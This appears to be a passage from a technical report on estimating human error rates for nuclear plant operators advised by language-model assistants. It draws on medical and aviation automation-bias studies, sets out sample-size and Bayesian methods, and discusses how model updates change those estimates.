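To include leading questions, the analyst has to start the tree one step earlier, with the operator's own first idea of the fault. Suppose that idea is wrong 20% of the time, and that operators err at these rates:

| First idea | Assistant's answer | Operator errs |
|---|---|---|
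| Right | Right | 0.005 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.20 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.08 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.70 |

If operators ask neutral questions and the assistant is wrong 5% of the time whatever they think, these rates average out to the original a of 0.30 and b of 0.02, and the total is 0.034. Now suppose they ask leading questions, and the assistant is wrong 3% of the time when their idea is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong:

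0.8 × (0.97 × 0.005 + 0.03 × 0.20) + 0.2 × (0.80 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.049

Almost all of the assistant's benefit has gone, although q has risen only from 0.05 to 0.064. An analyst who entered 0.064 in the original formula would get 0.038. That figure is too low because most of the wrong answers now go to operators who already believe them, which raises a to 0.51 even though operators' trust in the assistant has not changed.

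Engineers who test the assistant with neutral questions would therefore underestimate its errors in use. The plant could reduce the effect by having the software send the readings and a standard question. In the simulations by Lopez and colleagues, telling each of the three models tested that the clinician was unsure also recovered the accuracy lost to misleading opinions.

### When checking does not catch the error

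Language models can write incorrect text as fluently as correct text. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured text worsens automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Ashbach (2025) reports in *UC Irvine study finds mismatch between human perception and reliability* that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the text reflected the model's confidence.

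Without such a signal, the operator has to check the answer against something else, and the check may wrongly confirm it. The operator might read a procedure that covers the right pump but a different fault, for example. If v is the probability that the operator checks a wrong answer and f the probability that the check wrongly confirms it, then

a = (1 − v)·a₀ + v·[f·a₁ + (1 − f)·a₂]

Here a₀ is the error rate without a check, a₁ the rate after a false confirmation, and a₂ the rate after a check that does not support the answer.

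Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the effect of such checks. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant built on Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. After judging whether each passage supported the answer, they could change their own. The paper's counts give all four probabilities:

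| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor wrong alone | Doctor wrong with CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 171 (27%) | 67 (10%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 44 (48%) | 61 (66%) |
| All | 736 | 215 (29%) | 128 (17%) |

So q is 0.125, a is 0.66, b is 0.10 and u is 0.29. Without CORA's advice, the doctors would have missed nearly half of the questions it got wrong, so the advice accounts for the other 18 percentage points of a. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement on the other questions may have come from taking a second look.

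Doctors who answered correctly on their own and then saw a wrong answer gave up theirs in 17 of 48 cases. They switched in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one cited passage supported the wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they found no support. Converting these shares to the control room's u of 0.05 gives a₁ = 0.67 and a₂ = 0.13, and f is 23/48, or 0.48.

If every operator checks, a is 0.39 and the overall probability of error would be 0.038. If only 60% check, and the rest accept wrong answers as readily as operators with a false confirmation, a is 0.50 and the overall probability of error would be 0.044. That probability would be 0.053 if every check failed and 0.025 if none did, so the assistant's value depends heavily on the quality of the checks.

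These conversions rest on very few decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign the supportive citations at random, and the doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer. Doctors already persuaded by the answer may have judged its sources generously, so the citations may explain less of the difference than they appear to from the counts. Operators in an emergency might also check less than these doctors, who had to rate every passage before continuing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

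Asking the assistant again is a quicker check. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues, of Idaho National Laboratory, note that a language model can give different responses to the same prompt. Suppose an assistant has a 5% chance of being wrong each time it is asked about any fault, and its answers are independent. Two answers would both be wrong in 0.25% of events and would disagree in 9.5%, which would warn the operator. But if the assistant is always wrong on the same 5% of faults, the second answer repeats the first and gives no warning. To find out which pattern is closer to the assistant's actual behaviour, an analyst has to ask it each test question several times.

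Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs. Averaged over the models, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5%, which means many of those errors were inconsistent across runs. For suggestions that could do mild harm, 22% remained.

### Trials in which doctors chose whether to consult the model

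*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which doctors could choose whether to look at the assistant's answer, unlike those in the dermatology study, who had to. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

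Doctors given sound recommendations chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, and those given the flawed set did so in 76.1%. The flawed set had six cases, three with sound advice and three with wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three sound cases, and all six were equally hard, doctors were right 61.7% of the time on the three with wrong advice, so a is about 0.38. The trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 points would put a at 0.46. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so a must be higher for those who read the wrong advice, perhaps 0.5. The trial had no group without AI, so it gives no value for u.

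A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning. Seventy-two doctors with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 (November 2025), again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on assessments by three language models from other families. They scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

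That score combines right and wrong advice, so an analyst cannot tell how much of the gain came from a lower value of *a*. The traffic light may also work less well in practice, because researchers planted the errors it was tested on and there was no particular reason for other models to make the same ones. A fault that naturally misleads one language model may also mislead the other three, just as a hard fault can defeat both the adviser and the operator.

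### What researchers have proposed and tested for nuclear plants

Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, propose a language-model agent that helps operators with tasks in a reactor simulator. A more elaborate design includes an HRA calculation in the assistant itself. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, combine four components:

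- A procedure agent matches each step of the written procedure to the controls on the screen.
- A simulated operator estimates how long the steps will take and where a person might get confused.
- A risk agent uses a language model and the IDHEAS-ECA method to estimate the probability of a cognitive failure.
- A safety gate combines these estimates. If the risk is high, the system may only make suggestions, and a person must approve each action.

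The gate estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake while following the proposed steps. Its description doesn't include an estimate of the chance that the steps are for the wrong fault. A separate neural network diagnoses the fault first, and if the diagnosis is wrong, the gate could assign a low risk to a simple procedure that will not help. The gate also sends the steps for human approval when it predicts that the operator is overloaded, which is when the operator is least able to check them.

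NuHF-Claw's test used a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor and graduate students instead of licensed operators. The paper gives the number of students as three in one place and six in another. It reports three hours of data, but three people working for 20 to 40 minutes each could have produced at most two. *InSight-R* (2025) and *AutoGraph* (2025), which cover related systems, both describe six students with the same kind of verification card, so the data may come from the same sessions. Xiao and colleagues compared the simulated operator's timings with the students' cursor movements and report close agreement. They do not describe the students receiving the system's advice, and they report no numerical human error probability.

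Research on trust is at a similarly early stage. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers for Idaho National Laboratory and sorted them by four influences on an operator's trust: the model's trustworthiness, its performance, the operator's skill and the perceived risk. They found that people relied on automation more in some high-risk situations and less in others, so an analyst could not tell whether a multiplier for risk should be above or below 1. They note that nobody had yet studied how the risks of nuclear operation affect trust in language models. Their team was running experiments on colour-coded confidence levels and planned to compare students with laboratory employees.

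The same laboratory has proposed ways to test such assistants. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) sets out which evaluations need people and at what stage, including trials of the finished system in users' real work. Its example is a small language model that searches the NRC's public documents, a task without the time pressure of responding to a falling water level within 20 minutes. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* proposes a method that could separate misplaced trust from misplaced distrust, which is necessary for estimating a and b.

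Nobody appears to have published a measured HEP for control-room operators who use a language model. The closest figures come from the interface test by Xiao and colleagues, in which individual students made errors in 2.3% to 7.0% of their checks, but those students had no adviser.

### Whether 94% accuracy could be enough

Bye objects that 94% accuracy falls far short of one-in-a-million failure rates. One reply is that the plant needs a low error rate from the operator and the assistant together.

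The reply holds for the invented control room. With q = 0.06, a = 0.30 and b = 0.02, the overall probability of error is 0.037, lower than the operator's 0.05 without advice. The operator's failure rate need not be as low as one in a million, because an accident also requires both normal cooling and the standby pump to fail.

But the reply assumes that people remove more errors than they add. In the dermatology study, doctors ended up right on 31 of the 92 questions that CORA got wrong, and wrong on 67 that it got right. Their joint error rate was 17%, compared with 12.5% for CORA alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern in randomised trials by Goh and colleagues, with GPT-4 (March 2023), and by Everett and colleagues. In both, doctors with a model did not automatically do better than the model alone. The doctors in Goh's trial also took longer with GPT-4, and in the control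 room extra time raises the chance of missing the deadline.

Human checking could not bring the rate down to one in a million. With q = 0.06, operators would have to accept no more than one in 60,000 wrong answers, and almost never err when the answer was right. That is close to the limit for the most reliable human actions, which do not include judging a diagnosis. If the plant needs a rate of one in a million from a single function, Bye's objection holds.

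He suggests that operators could learn to stay alert if the assistant deliberately mixed bad advice with good, though he calls this a "wild idea". In the original example, doubling q to 0.10 would help only if a fell from 0.30 to below 0.16. Using bad advice only in training would avoid this problem, since operators would never receive the planted errors in a real emergency.

A more practical option in Bye's paper is to base the safety claim on conventional systems that work alongside the AI. The analyst would then give the assistant no credit in the risk model but would still have to include its mistakes. If the assistant wrongly told the operator that an automatic shutdown was a false alarm and the operator overrode the shutdown, the same mistake would have misled the operator and disabled the system meant to protect against the operator's errors.

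## Collecting data on human error under AI advice

To measure *a*, an analyst has to count how often the advice was wrong and how often an operator error followed. Nuclear researchers have collected data on operator error for decades, but mostly from operators who had no adviser.

### What each source records

Xing and colleagues write that ideal data for HRA would come from counting errors and attempts under the same conditions, repeating the measurement, and covering many kinds of people and tasks. They acknowledge that no such data exist. Their database for the NRC, IDHEAS-DATA, instead has 27 tables of results from simulators, plant maintenance, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement.

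Three programmes collect simulator data directly. The NRC's SACADA database records how plant operators perform in requalification training. Korea's HuREX, the source of EMBRACE's error probabilities, also uses training sessions. Idaho National Laboratory's Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) uses simpler simulators and recruits students as well as licensed operators, because students are much easier to find. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) compares HuREX with SHEEP.

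| Source | What it records | Who took part | Attempts counted? | Known whether advice was right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDHEAS-DATA | Error rates from many fields | Varies | Usually | Depends on the entry |
| SACADA | Unsatisfactory performance in training | Plant operators | Yes | No |
| HuREX | Errors in procedure steps | Licensed crews in full-scale simulators | Yes | No |
| Halden crew studies | Whether crews completed critical actions | Licensed crews | Yes | No adviser, but instrument faults are known |
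| SHEEP | Errors in procedure steps | 36 students and 36 licensed operators, each working alone | Yes | No adviser |
| Operating logs | Recommendations and actions | The plant's operators | Yes, if the plant logs every recommendation | Only if someone checks later |
| Incident reports | Failures | Staff involved | Rarely | Often, after an investigation |
| Expert judgement | Estimated probabilities | Panels of specialists | No | Yes, by assumption |

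HuREX is large, but it has the least data on the tasks most like judging advice. In 165 training runs in digital control rooms between 2017 and 2019, crews checked the state of an indicator 9,572 times and made 19 errors. They made only 12 diagnoses, all correct. From those 12, Park and colleagues estimate an error probability of 0.039, with a 90% range from 0.00016 to 0.145. EMBRACE's value for diagnosis is 0.00216, the same as for two other kinds of interpretation, so it cannot rest on those 12 diagnoses alone.

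Eleven of the HuREX runs combined a ruptured steam generator tube with a failure of the computerised procedures. These runs could show how crews cope when they lose an aid, but not how they respond when an aid misleads them.

HuREX also counts errors that crews later corrected. In the digital control rooms, crews corrected 15 of 27 errors in gathering information but only 10 of 77 in carrying out actions. An analyst estimating the probability of a human failure event has to remove the corrected errors first.

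### What IDHEAS-DATA holds on unreliable aids

One entry in IDHEAS-DATA comes close to giving a, b and u for the same task. It summarises an experiment by Sarter and colleagues in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft under time pressure. The pilots failed to prevent a stall in 7.9% of cases with an accurate status display, 20.6% without the display, and 73.6% with inaccurate information on it. (The accompanying text pairs the first two figures with the opposite conditions, but only the table's order makes an accurate display helpful.)

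The entry describes the display as 30% inaccurate. If the 73.6% covered every case with that display, pilots would have failed at least 62% of the time even when it was right. The figure therefore probably covers only the cases where the display was wrong, which makes a = 0.736, b = 0.079 and u = 0.206. Wrong information misled two-thirds of the pilots who would otherwise have succeeded. Converting this result to the invented control room gives a = 0.68, just above the earlier range of 0.20 to 0.67.

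Another entry comes from the Halden simulator. Crews had to start an emergency cooling method when the water in two steam generators fell below 12%, but two of the three level indicators had stuck at 16% and 14%. Seven of the ten crews failed to start it when they should have. With so few crews, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 35% to 93%. The crews were also busy with another recovery attempt, so the indicators may not explain all seven failures.

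The expert estimates in the database depend heavily on whether the error is visible. Six specialists put the chance that a crew fails to consult an alternative source at 0.012 if the main source is obviously wrong and at 0.32 if it is not. They were thinking of licensed crews whose members check one another, so their estimate of 0.32 does not support the invented operator's 0.30.

Analysts should use these entries rather than the multipliers that the NRC derived from them. The developers assigned a multiplier of 1.1 or 1.2 where the evidence showed that a condition harms performance but gave no error rates. Where a result combined two kinds of failure, they divided it equally by default. The de-icing result of 0.736 combines failures in understanding and deciding, so each would get 0.368. If the two failures are independent, the chance of at least one is then 0.60 rather than 0.736.

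The entries above come from a draft, which warns that nobody had independently verified them. The NRC released the final database, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January 2025 and followed it in July with *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025). An analyst should check any figure from the draft against these two publications before using it.

### Why incident reports and logs are not enough

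Suppose a plant has 12 reports of operators who followed wrong advice. If the adviser was wrong 15 times in the period the reports cover, a is 0.80, and if it was wrong 1,200 times, a is 0.01. Xing and colleagues cite a study of British railway accidents that attributes 15% of the contributing factors to familiarity and 13% to distraction. Such shares help an analyst decide which conditions to study, but they are not error probabilities.

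Incident reports are much more useful when someone also counts how often the task was attempted. Researchers did this for maintenance at German nuclear plants and found, for example, one error in 490 operations of a circuit breaker and one in 33 connections of a test cable. A plant could do the same for AI advice by logging every recommendation and later determining which ones were wrong.

Even a complete log rarely shows what the operator would have done alone, so the analyst cannot tell how much the advice contributed to a. A plant can recover some of this information by running the adviser for several months with its output hidden. The log then shows how often the adviser would have been wrong and w, the rate at which operators erred in those cases. Alternatively, in a random tenth of decisions, the software could ask operators to enter their own choice before it shows the recommendation.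 Choosing first may change how they respond, so the analyst should keep those decisions separate when estimating a.

### How many trials an analyst needs

For a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance d on either side of the estimate, the number of independent wrong-advice trials is about

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a)/d²

If a is near 0.30 and d is 0.05, n is about 320 wrong recommendations. In ordinary use, an adviser that is wrong 5% of the time would produce that many in about 6,400 decisions.

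To show with 95% confidence that operators almost never follow wrong advice, taken here as a below 0.01, a plant needs about 300 wrong-advice trials without an error. If a were 0.01, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 trials. If 5% of the advice is wrong (q = 0.05), collecting 300 such trials takes about 6,000 advised decisions, or 60 years at a plant that makes 100 a year. A single error raises the requirement to 473 wrong-advice trials.

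Deciding whether to install the adviser may take far fewer trials. In the control room, the adviser stops helping when a exceeds 0.62. If operators erred in 9 of 30 trials, the interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.46, well below that threshold.

The analyst also has to measure b, because the overall probability of error is more sensitive to b than to a. Misestimating a by 0.05 changes the estimated overall probability by 0.0025, while misestimating b by only 0.01 changes it by 0.0095. If b is 0.02, measuring it to within 0.01 takes about 750 trials in which the advice is right.

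### When the same people do many trials

These figures assume that every trial is independent. Twenty trials by one credulous operator reveal a lot about that operator and little about anyone else. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between two trials by the same person.

Skitka's cockpit experiment gives a rough value for ρ. About a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, and about another quarter followed two or fewer. If every student had had the same 65% chance of following each instruction, those shares would have been about 8% and 12%. A standard model in which this chance varies between students reproduces the observed shares when ρ is about 0.25.

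With that value, 16 operators who each receive 20 wrong recommendations provide as much information as 56 independent trials, not 320, so the margin of error is 0.12 instead of 0.05. More trials per operator would barely help, because 16 people can never provide the equivalent of more than 16/0.25, or 64, independent trials. If each operator received only two wrong recommendations, a margin of 0.05 would require about 200 operators.

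The claim that a is below 0.01 is also weaker. If 30 operators each made no errors in ten wrong-advice trials, the upper limit on a would be roughly 3%, not 1%. The same caution applies to SHEEP, because its 35,083 recorded opportunities for error came from 72 people.

Using only the first wrong recommendation each operator receives avoids this correlation, but again requires about 320 people. A programme with as many training runs as HuREX would need about six years to collect 320 observations at one per run, and longer if the same operators kept returning.

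### Combining published results with a small trial

Bayesian updating lets an analyst estimate an error probability from published evidence and revise it with data from the plant. If the prior is a Beta distribution, the analyst adds the number of new errors to one parameter and the number of new successes to the other.

The published experiments gave a range of 0.20 to 0.67 for a in the control room. A Beta distribution with parameters 5 and 7 has a mean of 0.42 and a 90% range of 0.20 to 0.65, so it represents that evidence fairly well. Suppose 20 licensed operators each receive one wrong recommendation in a simulator and five of them err:

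| | Errors | Successes | Mean of a | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | 5 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.20–0.65 |
| Simulator trial | 5 | 15 | – | – |
| Combined | 10 | 22 | 0.31 | 0.19–0.45 |

With b = 0.02, the combined range for a gives an overall probability of error between 0.028 and 0.042, below the 0.05 without advice. The chance that a exceeds 0.62 falls from about 8% to about one in 5,000. If b and u are right, the data from twenty operators settle whether advice lowers the overall probability of error, which the published studies left open.

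The result depends on how much weight the analyst gives the older studies. In this example they count as 12 trials. If the analyst had entered all 240 wrong instructions from Skitka's experiment as if they came from the same population, the combined mean would be 0.62. The data from licensed operators would hardly have affected it, and the adviser would appear useless. A low weight is easier to defend because Skitka's trials came from students flying a simulated aircraft.

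The new data must also be independent of the prior. Levine, for instance, used IDHEAS-DATA to help set the probabilities in her models and compared the results with experience at German nuclear plants. IDHEAS-DATA includes German maintenance data, so an analyst who follows this approach should make sure that the same events are not used in both the prior and the comparison.

### A study that does not give itself away

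Operators who know that a study concerns wrong advice will look for it. In the control room, researchers could instead add the adviser to regular simulator training and tell operators, truthfully, that it is sometimes wrong. The study could then run as follows:

1. Each operator makes about 20 advised decisions over several sessions, many of them routine. One recommendation, at a random point after the first few, is wrong.
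2. The researchers take the wrong recommendation from the adviser's real mistakes on simulated faults. An invented mistake might be easier to spot, or might occur on a fault that the adviser would have diagnosed correctly.
3. Other operators, whom the researchers choose at random, face the same fault without advice. Their error rate is w.
4. The researchers define failure in advance as not taking the action that works within 20 minutes. They also record which readings the operator opens, and when.
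5. Afterwards, they ask whether the operator expected a wrong recommendation, explain the study, and use a different fault for colleagues who may have heard about it.

The first wrong recommendation gives *a*, and the correct ones give *b*. If later sessions include a second wrong recommendation, the analyst should report it separately.

Separating the influence of the advice from shared difficulty takes many more operators than measuring a alone. In the earlier example, w was 0.212 and a was 0.30. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 380 operators who receive the wrong advice and another 380 who receive none.

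### From students to crews, and from simulators to plants

Students could supply those numbers, but their results do not convert to operators' results at a fixed rate. SHEEP used two simulators, the simple Rancor and the more complicated Compact Nuclear Simulator. Dividing all recorded errors by all opportunities gives these rates:

| Simulator | Students | Licensed operators | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
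| Rancor | 0.94% | 0.65% | 1.5 |
| Compact Nuclear Simulator | 0.95% | 0.30% | 3.2 |

The gap was wider on one task that required interpretation. Students misjudged or failed to identify the plant's overall status in 9 of 30 attempts on the more complicated simulator, while licensed operators made no errors in 30 attempts.

Park and colleagues also compared automatic and manual steps in Rancor startups. They estimated that automation made errors 4.1 times as likely among students, many of whom stopped watching the core temperature while the automatic control raised the reactor's output. For licensed operators the estimate was 1.7, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that expertise may remove the effect, but with 15 operators in each scenario the data are also compatible with a real effect among operators. The automation controlled the reactor and gave no advice, so neither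 figure is a multiplier for a.

The choice of simulator can affect error rates more than who uses it. When licensed operators had to adjust equipment continuously, they erred in 35% of attempts in Rancor, 0.8% in the Compact Nuclear Simulator and 5% in the full-scale simulators behind HuREX. The tasks were not identical, but error rates from a wrong-advice trial on a simple simulator could be just as inaccurate. Park and colleagues see such simulators as a complement to full-scale studies, not a replacement. Researchers could run the same wrong-advice trial with students and operators on a simple simulator, and with a smaller group of operators on a full-scale one, to measure how much results differ between participants and between simulators.

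Even a full-scale simulator differs from the plant because operators in training expect something to go wrong. A plant cannot test its operators with wrong advice during real operation, but its logs can show how often they open the supporting readings before they act. Suppose 90% open them in the simulator, where a is 0.30, but only 50% do in the plant. If operators who don't open the readings always follow the advice, those who do open them err 22% of the time in the simulator. If they err at the same rate in the plant, a there is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.22 = 0.61, almost at the point where the adviser stops helping.

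## Revising the estimate when the advice system changes

If a plant takes two years to measure a and b, the developer may have replaced the adviser by the time the results are ready. The measurements come from people working with the old version, so the analyst has to decide how far they still apply.

If only q changes, the analyst can enter its new value in the event tree and keep a and b. Suppose the control-room adviser starts to be wrong in 15% of events instead of 5%, while operators rely on it as before:

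P(error) = 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.062

The revised estimate is nearly double the original 0.034 and higher than the 0.05 without advice, because q now exceeds the break-even rate of 10.7%. Operators may not notice such a change. Some breast-screening readers did not notice when a familiar computer began to miss far more cancers.

### Which terms each change can move

| Change | Terms that can move | How the plant could notice |
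|---|---|---|
| New model version | q at once; a and b if its mistakes or its reputation differ | Run both versions on the same simulated faults |
| Different cases | q, a, b and u together | Compare recent faults with those in the original tests |
| Continued learning in service | q gradually; a and b later | Repeat a fixed set of simulated faults on a schedule |
| New interface or prompt | a and b for an interface; q as well for a prompt | Log which readings operators open, and rerun the faults after a change of prompt |

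A new version is the easiest change to notice because it has a release date. It may also change the operator's job. Correa-Jullian and colleagues point out that software updates to driverless vehicles can change how people and vehicles divide the work, and which procedures and tools are available. When an update changes the job, the analyst has to redo the task analysis as well as measure q.

The estimate may need revising even if the software stays the same, because the mix of faults can change. Suppose 10% of the plant's faults were hard when the analyst made the estimate, and ageing equipment raises that share to 20%. If the adviser and the unaided operator each still fail on 32% of hard faults and 2% of easy ones, their error probabilities, q and u, both rise from 0.05 to 0.08. If wrong advice misleads the same share of operators as before, and right advice prevents the same share of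 errors, the probability of operator error rises to 0.34 after wrong advice (a) and to 0.031 after right advice (b). The overall probability of error is then 0.056. An analyst who compared this with the old u of 0.05 would tell the plant to switch the adviser off, although operators would now fail on 8% of faults without it.

An advice system that learns continuously has no release date to prompt a review of the estimate. If it learns from each plant's own data, two plants that bought the same product may end up with different values of q.

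Developers may not count a reworded prompt as a new version, even though rewording can change a language model's answer. A redesigned screen can make errors more likely without changing q, so tests of the model alone would not detect the problem. For example, if the designers move the live gauges behind an extra click and a rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the overall probability of error becomes 0.044.

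### When a more accurate version leads to more errors

Operators learn where an AI advice system tends to go wrong. After a year of using one in a control room, they might check every diagnosis of a valve fault, because it makes most of its mistakes there, and accept its other diagnoses. An update can make that knowledge useless by changing where the mistakes occur.

Suppose a new version is wrong in 4% of events instead of 5%. In 1% of events it repeats an old mistake, which misleads 30% of operators as before. In the other 3% it is wrong about faults that the old version diagnosed correctly, and 67% of operators err, the top of the range from published experiments:

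0.01 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0.67 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.042

The adviser makes a fifth fewer mistakes, but the overall probability of error rises by a quarter. With q at 0.04, the update increases the overall probability of error if more than about 19% of the updated adviser's mistakes are new to the operators.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a short version of *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, reports a test of this effect with online workers. The workers inspected invented objects with the help of an AI called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so workers could not learn to do the task themselves, but they could learn when Marvin failed, for example on every blue square. They could accept Marvin's label or choose a "compute" option, which was always correct but earned nothing. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost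 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 objects and 85% of the time for the next 75. For some workers, the update only removed errors; for example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These workers did better than they would have without an update. For others, the update also introduced new errors, and they did worse than workers who kept the less accurate Marvin.

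The payoffs help to explain the result. Before the update, a worker who knew Marvin's weak spot perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. An update without new errors could raise this to 3.4 cents at most. But each new error that the worker accepted cost 20 cents, the 4 cents not earned plus the 16-cent penalty. Accepting new errors on just 1% of objects would cancel the 0.2-cent gain.

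Performance stabilised again as workers learned the new pattern. But they had feedback after every object, while operators at a plant with 100 advised decisions a year would see only about four mistakes from the new version in that time. Bansal and colleagues also found that people learn an AI's weak spots more easily when its errors follow a simple pattern and it fails every time that pattern occurs. The weak spots of a language model that gives different answers to the same question would be harder to learn.

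### Measuring and reducing new mistakes

Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score for updates:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

For the control-room update, C is 0.92/0.95, or 0.97, which is high even though three-quarters of the new version's mistakes are new. According to the paper, C is 0 if all the errors are new, but its formula gives 0 only if the new version fails on every case the old one got right. In the paper's example of a hospital adviser that improves from 95% to 98% accuracy, C would still be 0.98 if all the remaining errors were new. An analyst should therefore also calculate what share of the new version's mistakes are new.

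Ordinary retraining can produce much lower scores. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new version always performed better by a standard measure, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Few updates to an advice system already in use would involve a 25-fold increase in training data, so these scores may be unusually low.

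Developers can discourage new mistakes during training by adding a penalty to the usual loss, L:

New loss = L + λD

D equals L on cases that the old version got right and zero on all others. With λ = 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts double. In their tests, Bansal and colleagues could make updates somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

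More recent studies, such as the Norwegian screening study and the 2026 tests by Lopez and colleagues, compare versions or models without following the same users through an update, so they cannot show how *a* changes, though they can suggest where *q* will change. Because misleading opinions affected GPT-4o much more than Gemini 3 Pro, a hospital that replaced one with the other might see *q* change most for doctors whose initial opinion is wrong.

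Reliance can grow even if an update introduces no new mistakes. If q falls from 0.05 to 0.02, an operator's chance of receiving 50 correct recommendations in a row rises from 8% to 36%. If a then rose above 0.72, the overall probability of error would exceed the old 0.034, and the benefit of the update would be lost. But as long as b stays at 0.02, the overall probability could not exceed 0.04 even if operators accepted every wrong recommendation, so they would still do no worse than without the adviser.

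### A procedure for revising the estimate

The analyst can prepare for these changes when making the original estimate:

1. Record the model version, prompt, screen design and operator training behind each HEP, along with the adviser's error rate during the trial.
2. State the range of q over which the estimate holds. The combined data from published studies and 20 operators put a between 0.19 and 0.45. With b and u unchanged, the break-even rate is between 7% and 18%, so 7% is a cautious upper limit. A lower limit is also useful, perhaps 3%, because operators who see fewer mistakes may check less.
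3. Run every new version on a fixed set of simulated faults, and count both its mistakes and those that the old version did not make.
4. Review real recommendations, the mix of faults, and how often operators open the supporting readings.
5. Hold a new human trial if q leaves its range, if new mistakes exceed a set limit, if operators check much less often, or if the recommendation looks different on the screen.

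If q changes within the range and none of the other triggers applies, the analyst only has to recalculate.

Reviewing real recommendations is a slow way to detect a change. Suppose the plant reviews 100 a year and investigates if ten or more were wrong. If q is still 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is 3%. If q has risen to 0.15, the chance of detecting the rise is 94%. But a rise to 0.08, already outside the range, would trigger an investigation only 28% of the time. Testing the system on 1,000 simulated faults measures q to within about 1.4 percentage points, but it would not detect a change in the plant's real faults.

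A human trial after an update should include mistakes the new version makes, particularly those the old version didn't make. Repeating the old trial would show only how operators respond to mistakes that the adviser may no longer make.

### Freezing the adviser or approving changes in advance

A plant could avoid updates by freezing the adviser, but the plant's faults and its operators' reliance on the adviser could still change. Freezing also leaves the adviser's known mistakes uncorrected. If a new version would halve q to 0.025 without affecting a or b, installing it would reduce the overall probability of error from 0.034 to 0.027 and the accident frequency in the risk model from 0.000034 to 0.000027 a year.

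Manufacturers of medical AI can submit an optional predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised some of these plans.

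In the December 2024 text of its guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers set acceptance criteria in advance and compare each modified device with both the original and the previous version. Comparing it only with the previous version could hide a gradual decline. If each update were one percentage point worse than the last, six updates would raise the control-room adviser's q from 0.05 to 0.11, past the break-even rate. The FDA also recommends that the plan rule out any change that fails its criteria.

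In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the monitor to give fewer false alarms, provided that its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. If a retrained version can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission to add that claim. Even the permitted change could affect a, because nurses who hear fewer false alarms might take silence as stronger reassurance and catch fewer of the events that the monitor misses.

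The guidance lists questions for manufacturers to consider: whether testing on stored data is enough or users need to interact with the modified device, and how they will inform users, monitor performance and, where applicable, return to a previous version. These questions do not require manufacturers to measure a and b again. Returning to a previous version would restore that version's q, but operators might not return to their old habits.

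A nuclear plant that used a similar plan could add a limit on new mistakes. If familiar mistakes still mislead 30% of operators and new ones mislead 67%, the overall probability of error stays at or below 0.034 as long as

r ≤ (0.014 − 0.28q)/0.37

where q is the new version's error rate and r is the share of all events in which it makes a new mistake. For q = 0.04, this allows seven new mistakes in 1,000 simulated faults. For q = 0.025, it allows 18. The plant could install an update that met the limit and hold a human trial for one that did not. The plant should replace the 67% with its own figure when it has one.

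### When operators lose practice

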